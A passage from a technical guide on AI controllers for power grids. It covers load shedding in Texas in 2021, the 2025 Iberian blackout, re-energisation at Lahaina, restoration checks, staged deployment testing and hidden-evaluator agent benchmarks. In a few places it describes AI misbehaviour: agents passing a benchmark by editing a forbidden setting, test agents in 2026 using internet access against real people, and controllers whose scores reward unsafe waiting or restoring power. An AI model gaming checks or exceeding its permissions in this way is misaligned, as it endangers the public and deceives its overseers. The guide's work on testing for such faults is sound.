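| The battery can't keep a promise it has already made | Report the shortfall to the grid operator immediately |

A safety filter that the bidding software can't change should reject unsafe offers. It should have its own reading of the battery's charge and receive no price data, so a price of $5,000 would influence the check no more than a price of $50.

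Repricing needs more judgment, and a cap that is too low can do harm. If the software had to sell at $300 in the earlier example, the battery could be empty by 8:00, when there was a one-in-five chance of a severe shortage. The software should therefore record its forecast with every unusually high offer, so the owner and the market monitor can later check whether the forecast was honest.

Early reporting gives the grid operator time to buy replacement reserve. Suppose a fault cuts the battery's charge from 130 MWh to 90 MWh before its two-hour promise begins. It can now sustain only 45 megawatts instead of the promised 50. The software should report the missing 5 megawatts immediately, even though the owner will have to pay for them. Texas rules allow up to 60 minutes to update a plant's operating plan after its availability changes, but by then half of the two-hour promise would be over.

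Sometimes the grid operator will want the reserved energy sold. If ERCOT's software moves the reserve to another plant and dispatches the battery for energy, the 100 MWh is no longer promised, and the battery should follow the dispatch instruction. The bidding software shouldn't sell the energy before ERCOT makes that decision, even if the price makes the decision look obvious. If the software loses contact with the grid operator during a price spike, it should keep the 100 MWh and let the battery respond only to frequency, as its reserve contract requires.

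## Cutting and restoring supply during an outage

When a grid has used up its reserve and demand still exceeds supply, the operator has to disconnect some customers, which engineers call load shedding. Suppose demand is 10,000 megawatts and the plants can produce only 9,000. The operator can't give everyone 90% of their power, because frequency would keep falling until the plants disconnected to protect their machinery, and then nobody would have any power. Disconnecting 1,000 megawatts of demand keeps the other 9,000 supplied. A controller that normally tries to keep every customer connected therefore has to disconnect some of them quickly.

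### Relays that cut load by frequency

The fastest load shedding uses underfrequency relays. Each relay measures frequency at its own substation and opens its circuit when frequency falls below a set level, without waiting for a central computer. In Texas, the first block of relays acts at 59.3 hertz and disconnects 5% of the load, and utilities reserve at least 25% of the load for automatic cuts, according to FERC and NERC's official investigation, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021).

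In an earlier example, a small grid lost a 500-megawatt plant and its frequency fell at 0.5 hertz per second. If demand there is 9,000 megawatts, disconnecting a 5% block of it removes 450 megawatts and leaves a shortfall of 50 megawatts. Frequency then falls a tenth as fast, which gives the remaining plants time to raise their output.

Fixed blocks are often too large or too small, because the relays don't measure the shortfall. An adaptive scheme measures how fast frequency starts to fall and uses the earlier frequency formula to estimate the shortfall. But the estimate depends on knowing H, which was 3 seconds in the example. If solar has displaced some of the heavy machines and H is now 2 seconds, the same loss makes frequency fall at 0.75 hertz per second. A scheme that still assumes 3 seconds calculates a shortfall of 750 megawatts and cuts 250 megawatts too much. *AC Dynamics-aware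 Trajectory Optimization with Binary Enforcement for Adaptive UFLS Design* (2025) uses optimisation to design adaptive schemes, treating each cut as a yes-or-no choice.

Because of rooftop solar, cutting a circuit can also worsen a shortage. If the homes on a circuit use 12 megawatts and their panels produce 15, opening that circuit removes 3 megawatts of supply from the grid. A relay with settings from ten years ago would open it anyway, so utilities need to check which cuts still help at each time of day.

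### Texas, February 2021

Operators order supply cuts themselves when frequency falls slowly enough for them to act. Early on February 15, 2021, freezing weather disabled Texas power plants faster than ERCOT's operators could compensate.

| Time (a.m.) | Total cut ordered so far | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | 1,000 megawatts | 59.944 hertz |
| 1:45 | 2,000 megawatts | 59.820 hertz |
| 1:50 | 5,000 megawatts | 59.496 hertz |
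| 1:55 | 8,500 megawatts | 59.306 hertz |
| 2:00 | 10,500 megawatts | Rising, and above 60 by 2:02 |

Frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes below that level, relays would have disconnected about 17,000 megawatts of generation, which could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. The lowest reading was 59.304 hertz, just above the level that triggers the first block of automatic load shedding. About 276 megawatts of load tripped anyway because the frequency was so close to the relays' setting. Losing one more large plant at that moment would probably have tripped the whole block.

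Human operators ordered the cuts, local utilities carried them out, and the automatic part consisted of relays with fixed settings. No AI made these decisions. FERC and NERC concluded that the operators were right to shed load.

The order at 1:45 shows how hard it is to choose the size of a cut. Generation keeps failing while utilities carry out the order, so the cut has to cover more than the present shortfall:

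cut = D + g × τ

Here D is the current shortfall, g is the rate at which plants are failing, and τ is the time the order takes to have its effect. Plants producing 1,712 megawatts failed between 1:44 and 1:49, about 340 megawatts a minute. With a τ of five minutes, just keeping up would have required a cut of 1,700 megawatts. A further cut of 1,000 megawatts may have looked close to enough because a little over 1,500 had failed in the nine minutes before the order.

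An AI that recommends the size of a cut should therefore use a pessimistic value for g. Cutting too much is easier to correct than cutting too little. By 2:09 frequency had overshot to 60.094 hertz, and by 2:30 the operators had ordered 1,500 megawatts restored. The AI should also treat reported reserves with caution, because ERCOT later found that some companies hadn't promptly updated the figures for their plants.

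For a controller trained to keep customers supplied, cutting supply too late is a more dangerous error than cutting it unnecessarily. Cutting 3,000 megawatts for an hour deprives customers of 3,000 megawatt-hours, while a 61,000-megawatt blackout lasting 12 hours deprives them of 732,000. The cut is therefore worth making if waiting would raise the chance of such a blackout by more than about 0.4 percentage points. A controller will get this wrong if its score counts only the customers it disconnects itself, because a blackout caused by waiting would not affect that score.

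Some of the test environments described earlier have another form of this problem. In the 2021 competition, a simulated week ended in failure if any customer lost supply, so an agent got no credit for cutting off 5% of customers to keep supplying the others. Rafy's safety filter rejects any cut in demand above a fixed budget. A budget of 10% would have blocked the cuts that Texas needed, which reached 28% of load. The budget should apply in ordinary operation, and a separate emergency rule should replace it when frequency or a critical line limit is at risk.

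### Rotating the cuts and choosing who gets them

The emergency continued after frequency recovered. Over the next two days, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable in Texas, and load shedding reached 20,000 megawatts on the evening of February 15. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died across the affected region, most from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Load shedding saved the grid, but the harm it caused depended heavily on how long each household went without power.

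Utilities try to limit that time by rotating the cuts among circuits. The share of time each eligible circuit spends without power is:

share of time off = s / (1 − u − c)

Here s is the share of load that must be off, u is the share reserved for underfrequency relays, and c is the share exempt as critical, such as hospitals and police stations. With s at 28%, u at 25% and c at 15%, each eligible circuit is off 47% of the time. If the exempt share rises to 30%, each is off 62% of the time. If the exempt share reaches 47%, the eligible circuits stay off continuously and rotation stops.

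In Texas, utilities had difficulty rotating the cuts, and operators had to use some of the circuits meant for automatic shedding. Those circuits could no longer protect the grid if frequency fell again, because a relay can't disconnect load that is already off. An AI planning the rotation must subtract those circuits from the load it counts as available for automatic shedding.

Most of the gas production and processing sites that investigators surveyed were also missing from the list of critical sites exempt from the cuts, so some lost power and sent less gas to power plants. FERC and NERC couldn't determine how much this added to the shortage, because the storm was also cutting power to gas sites. If a site that uses 5 megawatts supplies the gas for a plant producing 200, disconnecting it worsens the shortfall by 195 megawatts. Two utilities in the neighbouring region avoided this by contacting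 gas companies during the emergency and either sparing their sites or confirming that the sites had their own generators.

Which circuits a controller cuts would depend on a value judgment in its objective. Suppose it needs 20 megawatts and can disconnect either 4,000 homes using 5 kilowatts each or 10,000 homes using 2 kilowatts each. If told to disconnect the fewest customers, it would cut off the larger homes every time. It might cut off the smaller ones every time if told to minimise economic loss, with loss estimated from what households would pay to avoid an outage. Poorer households can't pay as much, even when the cold is just as dangerous to them.

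People should decide how to choose which circuits to disconnect before an emergency occurs. Operators with only minutes to act can't consult the public, but a regulator planning ahead can hold hearings, and districts that object can challenge the rule. Hospitals and residents who depend on medical equipment also need to know in advance whether to arrange backup power. One reasonable rule would be to disconnect next the eligible circuit with the fewest outage hours so far, and to limit how long each cut lasts. The rule also needs provisions for people whom an hour without heat could kill.

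A fixed list can't reflect the day's events. For example, a hospital's generator may have failed, or a new gas site may be missing from the list. An AI can compare the list with current data and report conflicts, but an authorised person should approve any change. Texas passed a law in June 2021 that requires a yearly map of the electricity supply chain to identify which sites need priority in extreme weather. Only gas sites prepared to operate in such weather can qualify as critical, which limits the incentive to claim an exemption that lengthens everyone else's outage.

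### Iberia, April 2025

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds, and automatic load shedding couldn't prevent it. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the collapse to several interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generator disconnections, and does not list AI as one of them.

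The problem was excessive voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the findings, gives this sequence.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and Iberia loses step with the rest of Europe |
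| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the panel, put the point of no return at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. That was 21 seconds after the disconnection in Granada and two seconds after the one in Badajoz.

Each disconnection made the next more likely. Generators can lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing work. When a generator that is absorbing reactive power disconnects, voltage rises, which can push other generators past the level at which they disconnect too. Many Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. For example, a solar plant that absorbs 40 units when generating 200 megawatts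 absorbs only 20 when generating 100 megawatts, even if voltage is too high.

The voltage margin was also very small. Spain allowed voltage on its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, but generators could disconnect at 435 or 440, according to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. Operators had to connect reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand. About 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. Operators had disconnected some reactors earlier, when voltage was low during the oscillations. The measures that calmed those oscillations also reduced the load on the lines, which raised voltage. A controller handling the oscillations would also have needed to check how its measures affected voltage.

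Load shedding responded to the later fall in frequency and couldn't correct the voltage. Cutting off customers can even raise voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power than they use. Engineers therefore have to choose in advance the right signal to trigger an automatic emergency response. ENTSO-E recommends updating the defence plans to deal with fast voltage changes.

With two seconds left, neither an operator nor a language-model agent could have prepared a plan, but automatic voltage control at plants and automatically switched reactors could have responded if they were set correctly. An AI could have been more useful earlier, after voltage began to vary noticeably around 10:30 that morning. It could have warned that the operating limit was too close to the disconnection level and proposed connecting more reactors while operators still had time.

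The official severity scale can also leave out dangerous overvoltages, because it counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces a passage of the final report stating that Spanish voltage exceeded 1.1 times its nominal level for 16 seconds. A controller trained to avoid violations on that scale would have received no voltage penalty before the blackout.

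### Controllers that learn to shed load

Researchers have tried to replace fixed settings with controllers that adapt to each emergency. HADREC, an early project at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, used reinforcement learning for real-time emergency control. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists HADREC and sets conditions for new control-room tools, one of which is that staff must be able to take manual control if a tool malfunctions. Nobody could do that in an emergency lasting seconds, so fixed relays would have to stay in service as a backup to the learned controller.

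A typical task for such a controller is to restore voltage after a short circuit. The dip in voltage can stall air conditioners, which then draw several times their normal current and keep voltage low. Cutting off some of them lets voltage recover. In outline, the controller's reward at each step is:

r = −a × (voltage shortfall) − b × (load cut)

A large extra penalty usually applies if voltage hasn't recovered by a deadline. The weights a and b determine how long the controller waits. Suppose it can either cut 50 megawatts immediately or wait. If it waits, voltage recovers by itself in 80% of cases, and the controller has to cut 150 megawatts in the other 20%. Waiting then loses 30 megawatts on average, so the controller learns to wait. But if one case in 100 ends in a blackout of 10,000 megawatts, the average loss from waiting rises to almost 130 megawatts, and cutting early is much better.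 A training set of 200 random faults has a 13% chance of containing no such blackout.

Later work has moved from single faults to whole cascades. *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to improve an influence graph, which represents how one outage makes others more likely. This approach suits cascades that resemble known ones. An influence graph built from past line outages would probably have missed the Iberian collapse, because it was Europe's first overvoltage blackout.

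*Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) still lists safety constraints, the amount of training required, and rare but critical failures as obstacles to using reinforcement learning in practice. Emergencies consist almost entirely of such failures, so success in simulation is weaker evidence in emergencies than in ordinary dispatch. For now, it is safer to use learning offline to search for better relay settings, which engineers can then test and install in simple devices that act without the learned model.

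### Rerouting around a fault

After a local fault, the aim is to isolate the damage and restore power to everyone else, by another route where necessary. Suppose a circuit has four sections in a row and a tree falls on section 2. The breaker at the substation opens and all four sections lose power. The sensor between sections 1 and 2 recorded a large fault current and the sensor between sections 2 and 3 didn't, so the fault is in section 2. The software opens the switches on both sides of it, restores section 1 from the substation, and can supply sections 3 and 4 from a neighbouring circuit.

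Locating a fault depends on correct sensor readings. If the sensor between sections 2 and 3 has lost its connection, the fault could be in section 2 or anywhere beyond it. Software that treats the missing signal as "no fault current" would place the fault in section 2 and might send power into a broken line in section 3. The software should leave every section that could contain the fault disconnected until a crew finds the damage.

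The neighbouring circuit also needs enough spare capacity. If it has 3 megawatts to spare, it can supply section 4 but not both sections. After an outage of several hours, even section 4 may need too much power, because heaters or air conditioners that normally run at different times all start together. If the section's demand doubles from 2 to 4 megawatts, restoring it overloads the neighbouring circuit and may disconnect both circuits.

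### Lahaina, August 2023

Restoring power to a damaged line can do far more harm than the outage. On the night of August 7 to 8, 2023, strong winds caused repeated faults on the power grid in Maui, Hawaii. Federal fire investigators reconstructed the night in the ATF's *Fire Scene Examination* (2024). Breakers opened after faults at 2:44, 3:30 and 5:00 a.m., and at 5:00 electricity meters went offline at the high school and several other Lahaina addresses. At 6:34 a.m., a resident reported sparks and fire at a nearby utility pole.

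The Maui Fire Department found that the "re-energization of broken utility lines" caused the Lahaina wildfire, as quoted in The Garden Island's *Re-energizing of downed power lines sparked Lahaina wildfire, report concludes*. Molten metal fell into dry vegetation below the pole, and a live line fell to the ground and started more fires. ATF investigators first examined the scene ten days later, after a firm hired by the utility had removed the electrical equipment. The evidence for the cause is still strong, because witnesses had filmed the line sparking on the ground.

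Firefighters contained the fire that morning and left at 2:18 p.m., but smouldering material rekindled it at 2:52. The fire killed at least 102 people, damaged or destroyed 2,207 buildings and caused losses of about $6 billion. Neither investigation found AI to be a cause, but the lesson for an AI is the same whether a person or an automatic device restored the power.

Before the fire, the weather service issued a fire-weather warning at 3:17 a.m. and, a minute later, a wind alert that mentioned power lines might come down. A private network of home sensors, whose maker says it uses AI to detect electrical faults, also recorded disturbances on Maui from 12:03 a.m. until the outage at 5:00. Investigators used the sensor readings to reconstruct events, but a restoration controller could use the same kind of data before a fire, as a reason to keep a line off until someone inspects it.

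A line that stays on after being re-energised may still be broken. The morning fire involved a 12.47-kilovolt circuit, on which the voltage between one wire and the ground is 7,200 volts. If a broken wire lands on dry ground with a resistance of 500 ohms, it draws 7,200 / 500, or about 14 amps. Normal demand on such a circuit can be hundreds of amps, so an ordinary relay may not detect the extra current, even while the wire throws sparks. Re-energising a line to see whether the breaker trips is therefore a dangerous test in dry, windy weather.

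A service score rewards the AI for restoring power before a crew has inspected the line. If 2,000 customers wait two hours for an inspection, the score counts 240,000 minutes of lost supply but gives no credit for preventing a fire. Suppose an hour without power costs each customer $20, so the inspection costs $80,000. If a fire would cause $6 billion in losses, the inspection is worthwhile when it averts more than a 1 in 75,000 chance of one, even before counting deaths.

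Keeping a line off can also lead to deaths, for example if it powers the pumps that firefighters need for water. The utility should then power the pumps by another route or with a mobile generator while the inspection continues. Hawaiian Electric has since started a programme of preventive shutoffs in dangerous weather and begun installing 78 AI fire-detection cameras, according to Maui Now's *Lahaina wildfire ruled ‘accidental,’ caused by downed power line*. The cameras can help find a fire early, but they can't show that a line is safe to switch on.

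### Restarting after a full blackout

Most large power plants need electricity to start, so a grid with no power has to get it from a neighbouring grid or from black-start plants, which can start by themselves. Operators use this power to start larger plants, then connect some customers to each one and gradually join the separate powered areas. After the 2025 blackout, this took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain.

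Each island is small, so each block of customers reconnected has a large effect on its frequency. Suppose an island has 400 megawatts of machines running at 50 hertz, with an inertia constant H of 4 seconds. Connecting 20 megawatts of customers makes the frequency start to fall at 50 × 20 / (2 × 4 × 400) = 0.31 hertz per second. On a grid with 100,000 megawatts of machines, the same step would hardly change the frequency. Operators commonly limit each step to about 5% of the capacity running, which here is 20 megawatts. If demand has doubled after the long outage, they should connect only customers who normally use 10 megawatts in total.

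Pressure to restore customers quickly can lead to bad decisions at this stage. Operators sometimes connect a block of homes before a hospital because the plant needs a steady load of that size to stay stable. At other times, they send power to another plant's pumps before reconnecting customers. A controller scored on the number of customers restored in the first hour might connect too many and shut down the island, and the restoration would have to start again.

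Energising a long, unloaded line can also push voltage too high. A 400-kilovolt line produces roughly 0.6 megavars of reactive power per kilometre, so a 200-kilometre line produces about 120 megavars. If the island's plants can absorb only 80, the controller has to connect a reactor first or choose a shorter route.

Before joining two islands, operators have to match their voltage and frequency and wait until their alternating currents are almost in step. A difference of 0.1 hertz shifts the angle between them by 36 degrees per second. If the switch must close within 10 degrees of alignment, the opportunity lasts just over half a second. A dedicated relay should time the closing, after a person or controller has decided to join the islands.

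### Checks before each switching step

Restoration usually leaves time to ask an operator, so under the deferral rule the controller should normally ask. Whether the operator or the controller decides, each step must pass every relevant check separately, and a check that returns no result counts as failed.

| Check | Evidence needed | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The fault is isolated | Fault sensors agree, and the switches on both sides show open with no current | Leave every section that could contain the fault off |
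| The line is intact | An inspection since the last fault or storm damage | Send a crew |
| Nobody is working on or near it | Each crew leader has confirmed that the crew is clear and has removed its safety earths | Keep the physical locks in place |
| It can't start a fire | Current weather warnings, and an inspection of the ground below the line | Keep it off while the warning lasts |
| The returning load fits | A high estimate of demand, compared with line ratings and reserve | Connect a smaller block |
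| Voltage and frequency will stay within limits | A simulation using the network as it is now | Ask an operator to study the step |
| Two live parts are in step | A reading from the synchronising relay | Don't join them |
| The step follows the agreed priorities | The current list, approved by people | Refer the choice to the operator |
| The step can be undone | A tested breaker that will open quickly, with automatic reclosing turned off | Choose another route |

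Each approval should expire after a set time, or immediately if a new fault, weather warning or crew appears in the area.

The controller should compare the result of each step with its prediction before taking the next. If it energises a section with 300 electricity meters and only 180 report power, the line may be broken partway along. It should open the switch immediately and send a crew, even though the 180 customers will lose power again.

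## How utilities and regulators can test a controller before it is deployed

A restoration controller that ignores missing meter reports, or a bidding program that sells reserve it has already promised, can run for months before anyone notices the fault. A utility should look for such faults before the controller can operate real equipment, then make the tests more realistic and give the controller more authority in stages. A regulator can ask to see the results of each stage before allowing the next.

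### Six stages

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide, recommends a similar sequence for learned controllers: tests on unseen scenarios, simulator stress tests, replay on a digital twin, shadow mode and a small live trial. Full deployment comes only after staff have tested the monitoring and the procedure for returning to the old system. Testing for a power grid also needs a stage with real hardware and one in which operators receive the controller's advice.

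| Stage | Enter when | Leave when |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past events | The developer has frozen the version, and the utility has written down the pass marks | The controller causes no breach that operators avoided, and engineers can explain every large difference |
| Simulation with rare faults | The simulator reproduces recorded disturbances within an agreed error | The controller handles every listed event, and its breach rate is below the agreed bound |
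| Hardware in the loop | Real devices accept the controller's command format | The slowest response meets its deadline, and the fallback action starts when a device or data link fails |
| Shadow mode | The controller has live data but no means of sending commands | It has met the pass marks through a summer and a winter peak |
| Advice to operators | Operators have practised rejecting faulty proposals | Operators still catch enough planted faults and have time to answer |
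| Limited control | Staff have tested the stop switch on the live equipment | The controller completes the agreed period without causing a breach |

If the developer changes the controller after a failure, testing should restart at the first stage, because a repair can introduce a new fault.

Replay is limited because the recorded data apply only until the controller does something the operators didn't. If a controller replaying the Texas emergency of February 2021 cuts more load at 1:45 a.m. than the operators did, the frequency recorded at 1:50 no longer applies, and a network twin has to compute what would have happened. The utility should also keep some test events out of the training data. That is difficult with a language model, which may have read the official report on a famous blackout, so testers should change the names, times and sizes.

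The simulator must have no connection to live equipment, because an agent with a working substation login could cause a real blackout during a simulated one. A similar failure occurred in 2026, when AI agents in a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used their internet access to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring that followed.

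In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a simulator feeds voltages and frequencies to actual relays, inverters and control computers, and their responses change the simulated grid. Such a test would have exposed the weakened response at Hornsdale, whereas a purely simulated battery would have passed because it would have kept the agreed setting.

In shadow mode, the controller runs on live data and staff record its decisions, but the existing system still controls the grid. In the next stage, operators see the controller's decisions as advice. California's grid operator uses AI at roughly this stage. It uses a multi-agent system in daily outage management, and operators keep the final authority, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an article by the software vendor OATI.

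A controller given limited control should start with equipment whose worst misuse the grid can absorb. A 20-megawatt battery that switches from full charging to full discharging changes the balance between supply and demand by 40 megawatts, so the grid needs at least that much spare reserve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes A/B testing, which sends a fraction of the work through the new controller. This limits harm less on a grid than on a website, because all of a grid's customers share the same frequency.

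The stop switch must start the fallback action, because freezing the last command could leave a battery discharging until it is empty. The switch also has to work when communications fail, so equipment that receives no signal for a set number of seconds should start the fallback by itself. Staff should test the switch without warning and measure how long the equipment takes to respond.

### Tests for particular behaviours

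A controller's objective rarely conflicts with a safety margin in ordinary cases, so testers have to create those conflicts on purpose. They also need to include harmless cases that look similar, or a controller that refuses everything unusual will pass every test.

| What testers change | Right response | Harmless case to mix in |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the profit from exceeding a limit | Stay within an absolute limit at any price | A very profitable action within every limit |
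| Record a line's rating as 100 megawatts when it is 80 | Use the lower rating and report the conflict, if other data reveal it | A genuine increase on a cold, windy night |
| Remove a line that was always in service during training | Bring flows down before the emergency rating expires, and prepare for the next outage | The loss of a lightly loaded line |
| Delay the operator's answer past the deadline | Start the fallback at the deadline | An answer that arrives just in time |
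| Have the operator order a flow above the emergency rating | Decline, name the limit, offer an alternative and leave the manual controls alone | A sound order to cut off customers |
| Offer $5,000 per megawatt-hour for energy promised as reserve | Sell only the free energy | An instruction from the grid operator that releases the reserve |

The profit test measures a controller's real penalty price, even if its developer never chose one. In the triangle grid, each megawatt sold beyond the 80-megawatt cap earns the $40 price difference between A and B. Testers can raise that difference until the controller proposes 81 megawatts. If the limit is allowed to carry a price, the controller should first propose 81 megawatts when the difference reaches the price the grid operator set.

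Testers could locate the switching point between $0 and $100,000 to within a dollar by halving the range 17 times. But this works only if a controller that breaches the limit at one price also breaches it at every higher price. A learned controller may breach it at $3,000 but not at $5,000, so testers should try many prices under different conditions. They should also check how the software handles extreme inputs, because if it caps prices at $5,000, a test at $100,000 only repeats the test at $5,000.

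Testers should run the profit test with the safety filter on to measure what would reach the grid, then again with it off to see how much the system depends on the filter. That dependence matters if the filter has a wrong rating.

In the corrupted-rating test, testers should change every copy of the rating that the controller and the filter read, and judge the result with a separate model that uses the true rating. Xia found that earlier work on grid agents, including Rafy's test with no unsafe releases, never corrupted the evidence that both the agent and its safety check relied on. Sometimes nothing in the available data reveals the false rating, so no controller could catch it, but those cases still show how large a margin the utility needs.

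For the lost-line test on a 186-line grid, the developer could exclude the loss of 20 lines from the controller's training. Testers would then remove each of those lines twice, once with the network records correctly listing it as out of service and once with the records still listing it as in service. In the second version, the controller should detect that its flow predictions are failing and stop switching lines.

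A program can play the operator in these tests at first. Its response times should come from records of real shifts, including the slowest responses. It should also approve some bad proposals, because the filter has to catch those.

The reserve test works only if the simulated grid later calls on the reserve, because otherwise overselling appears to add profit without any penalty. Testers can repeat the test with a charge reading that is 5 megawatt-hours too high, or after a settings change that weakens the battery's response.

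Four measures cover all these tests:

- breach rate = breaches / cases in which the controller could have avoided one
- missed flags = detectable problems it didn't report in time / all detectable problems
- needless refusals = sound actions or instructions it refused / all sound ones
- response time = the time within which it completes 99% of its responses

Each measure, such as breaches of safety limits or refusals of sound actions, needs its own pass mark. Suppose testers give two controllers 1,000 unsafe cases and 1,000 sound ones. One causes no breaches but refuses 400 sound actions, and the other causes 10 breaches and refuses 20 sound actions. Their overall error rates are 20% and 1.5%, so the controller that breaches limits would get the better score if testers measured only overall accuracy.

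### Mjölnir and Stormbreaker

The US Energy Department opened two testbeds in 2026, both developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, that utilities can use for part of this work. The first, Mjölnir, opened in April. Users upload an AI model and attack it, for example to manipulate its behaviour or extract private data. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), the results show how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak sensitive data, and how it performs after a failure or compromise. A utility can therefore compare two forecasting models under the same attack before it buys one.

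Stormbreaker, announced in July, extends Mjölnir to language models and agents. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an ordinary benchmark changes only the model, although the result also depends on the instructions, tools and surroundings. With Stormbreaker's configuration transfer, users can vary one or more of these parts in a controlled experiment and measure the effect.

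A controller with five parts and three options for each has 3⁵ = 243 possible configurations, which take 2,430 runs to test if each needs ten. Changing one part at a time takes 11 configurations and 110 runs, but it misses faults that appear only when two parts change together. For example, a new switching tool may be safe under the old instructions but dangerous under new ones that tell the agent to restore customers faster. A utility can start with single changes, then test every combination that involves switching or other actions that are hard to undo.

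Stormbreaker's other method, limit discovery, makes a scenario progressively harder until the model fails. The profit test works the same way. Testers could also extend Hu and colleagues' experiment, which made demand swings 1.4 times as large, by raising the multiplier to 1.6, 1.8 and beyond until most runs ended early. This would show how large the swings must be for the controller to fail, but not how often swings that large occur on the real grid.

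Both testbeds come from the department's cybersecurity office, and Stormbreaker also covers how attackers could use AI. The announcements give no pass marks or results for particular models. Stormbreaker is designed to avoid a single fixed threshold, which makes sense for research, but a utility or regulator still has to decide how well a controller must perform before it is deployed.

### Benchmarks with a hidden evaluator

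A developer who knows the test cases can tune a controller to them, deliberately or not. Two related benchmarks for language-model agents therefore keep the answers from the agent. One of them, *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), gave agents a simulated grid with 39 nodes and 46 lines that could fail. The agents had to find the 20 worst pairs of line failures out of 1,035, but could simulate only 80 pairs. A hidden evaluator had simulated all 1,035, and agents received credit only for pairs they had both simulated and submitted.

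| Method | Average number of the 20 worst pairs found and submitted |
|---|---|
| Script that tries the most heavily loaded lines first | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 1.6 |
| Random choice | 1.6 |
| Command-R | 0.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.3 |

The best language model did worse than a simple script, even though it could call the script's ranking as a tool. Command-R found 2.6 of the worst pairs on average, but it submitted a report in only one of the eight versions of the task. None of the language models tried to fix the overloads, while a script that moved generation reduced them by 7.7%.

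OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.5, so these scores are probably out of date. The comparison with a simple script is still worth copying. If a utility's existing software finds ten of the worst failures and the new agent finds six, the agent isn't ready to replace it, however convincing its report looks.

The benchmark also defines a false-safe rate, which is the share of dangerous cases missing from an agent's supported report. It counts the worst 5% of pairs, 52 in all, as dangerous. An agent may submit only 20, so even a perfect agent would miss 32, a false-safe rate of 62%. A utility that adopts this measure should let the agent report every dangerous case it finds and should also include voltage, which the pilot ignores.

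*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens in the seconds after a disturbance. In one task, agents had to repair a computer model of a solar plant whose controls made voltage oscillate. They could change four settings and had five attempts to pass a suite of eight tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten runs, and Haiku 4.5 in nine. The evaluator scored compliance separately from success, because an agent could have passed by editing a setting it had no permission to change.

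In the other task, agents had to rank ten short circuits, simulate the three worst and test possible remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all ten runs, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 completed nine, and Haiku completed seven. A small Qwen model completed none. Most of Haiku's and Qwen's failures came from trouble operating the simulation software, not from poor judgment about the faults.

The agents' estimates before simulation were less reassuring. For one of the three worst faults, the true lowest voltage was 0.655 of nominal. Typical estimates from the five models that completed runs ranged from 0.679 to 0.72, all making the fault look less severe than it was. The largest error was bigger than the 5% by which voltage may normally fall below nominal, so an operator should never see such an estimate without the simulation result.

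Median run times ranged from about 6 to 12 minutes. That is fast enough for an hourly study, but the slower runs would miss the nine-minute deadline for the overloaded line in the earlier example.

*PowerBench* (2026) found that leading models did reasonably well on problems involving a single device but struggled with those involving several, and that many failures came after the agent had retrieved the right evidence. A test that checks only whether an agent retrieved the right evidence would therefore pass some agents that drew the wrong conclusion. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) generates hidden cases from random seeds and includes a procedure for finding faults in the tasks and the evaluator. Utilities need such a procedure too, because a wrong line rating in the evaluator could fail a safe controller or pass a dangerous one.

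Hidden test cases become less useful with repeated use. If a bad controller has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a vendor who submits 20 slightly different bad versions has a 64% chance that at least one passes. A regulator or independent laboratory should hold the cases, record every attempt and draw new cases each time. The open version of PowerAgentBench-SS can't provide this secrecy because it may compute the answers on the user's machine, but its design also allows a sealed version on a separate server.

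### How many tests are enough

If a controller has the same probability p of a breach in each independent test, the chance of completing n tests without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Showing that p is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 tests without a breach. With one breach, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim requires about 470,000 tests. If the developer then fixes the fault, the count restarts at zero because the earlier tests were of a different controller.

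A model that succeeds in ten out of ten trials could still have a failure rate as high as 26% (the exact one-sided 95% upper bound), so the benchmark's small samples don't show that GPT-5.5 is more reliable than Opus 4.7.

Even a breach rate of 1 in 100,000 decisions may be too high. A controller that makes a decision every five minutes makes about 105,000 a year, so it would have roughly one breach a year at that rate. To show that breaches happen less than once in ten years, the utility would need about 3 million tests.

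The tests also have to be independent, and consecutive decisions on the same day are not. A rough correction is:

effective number of tests = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

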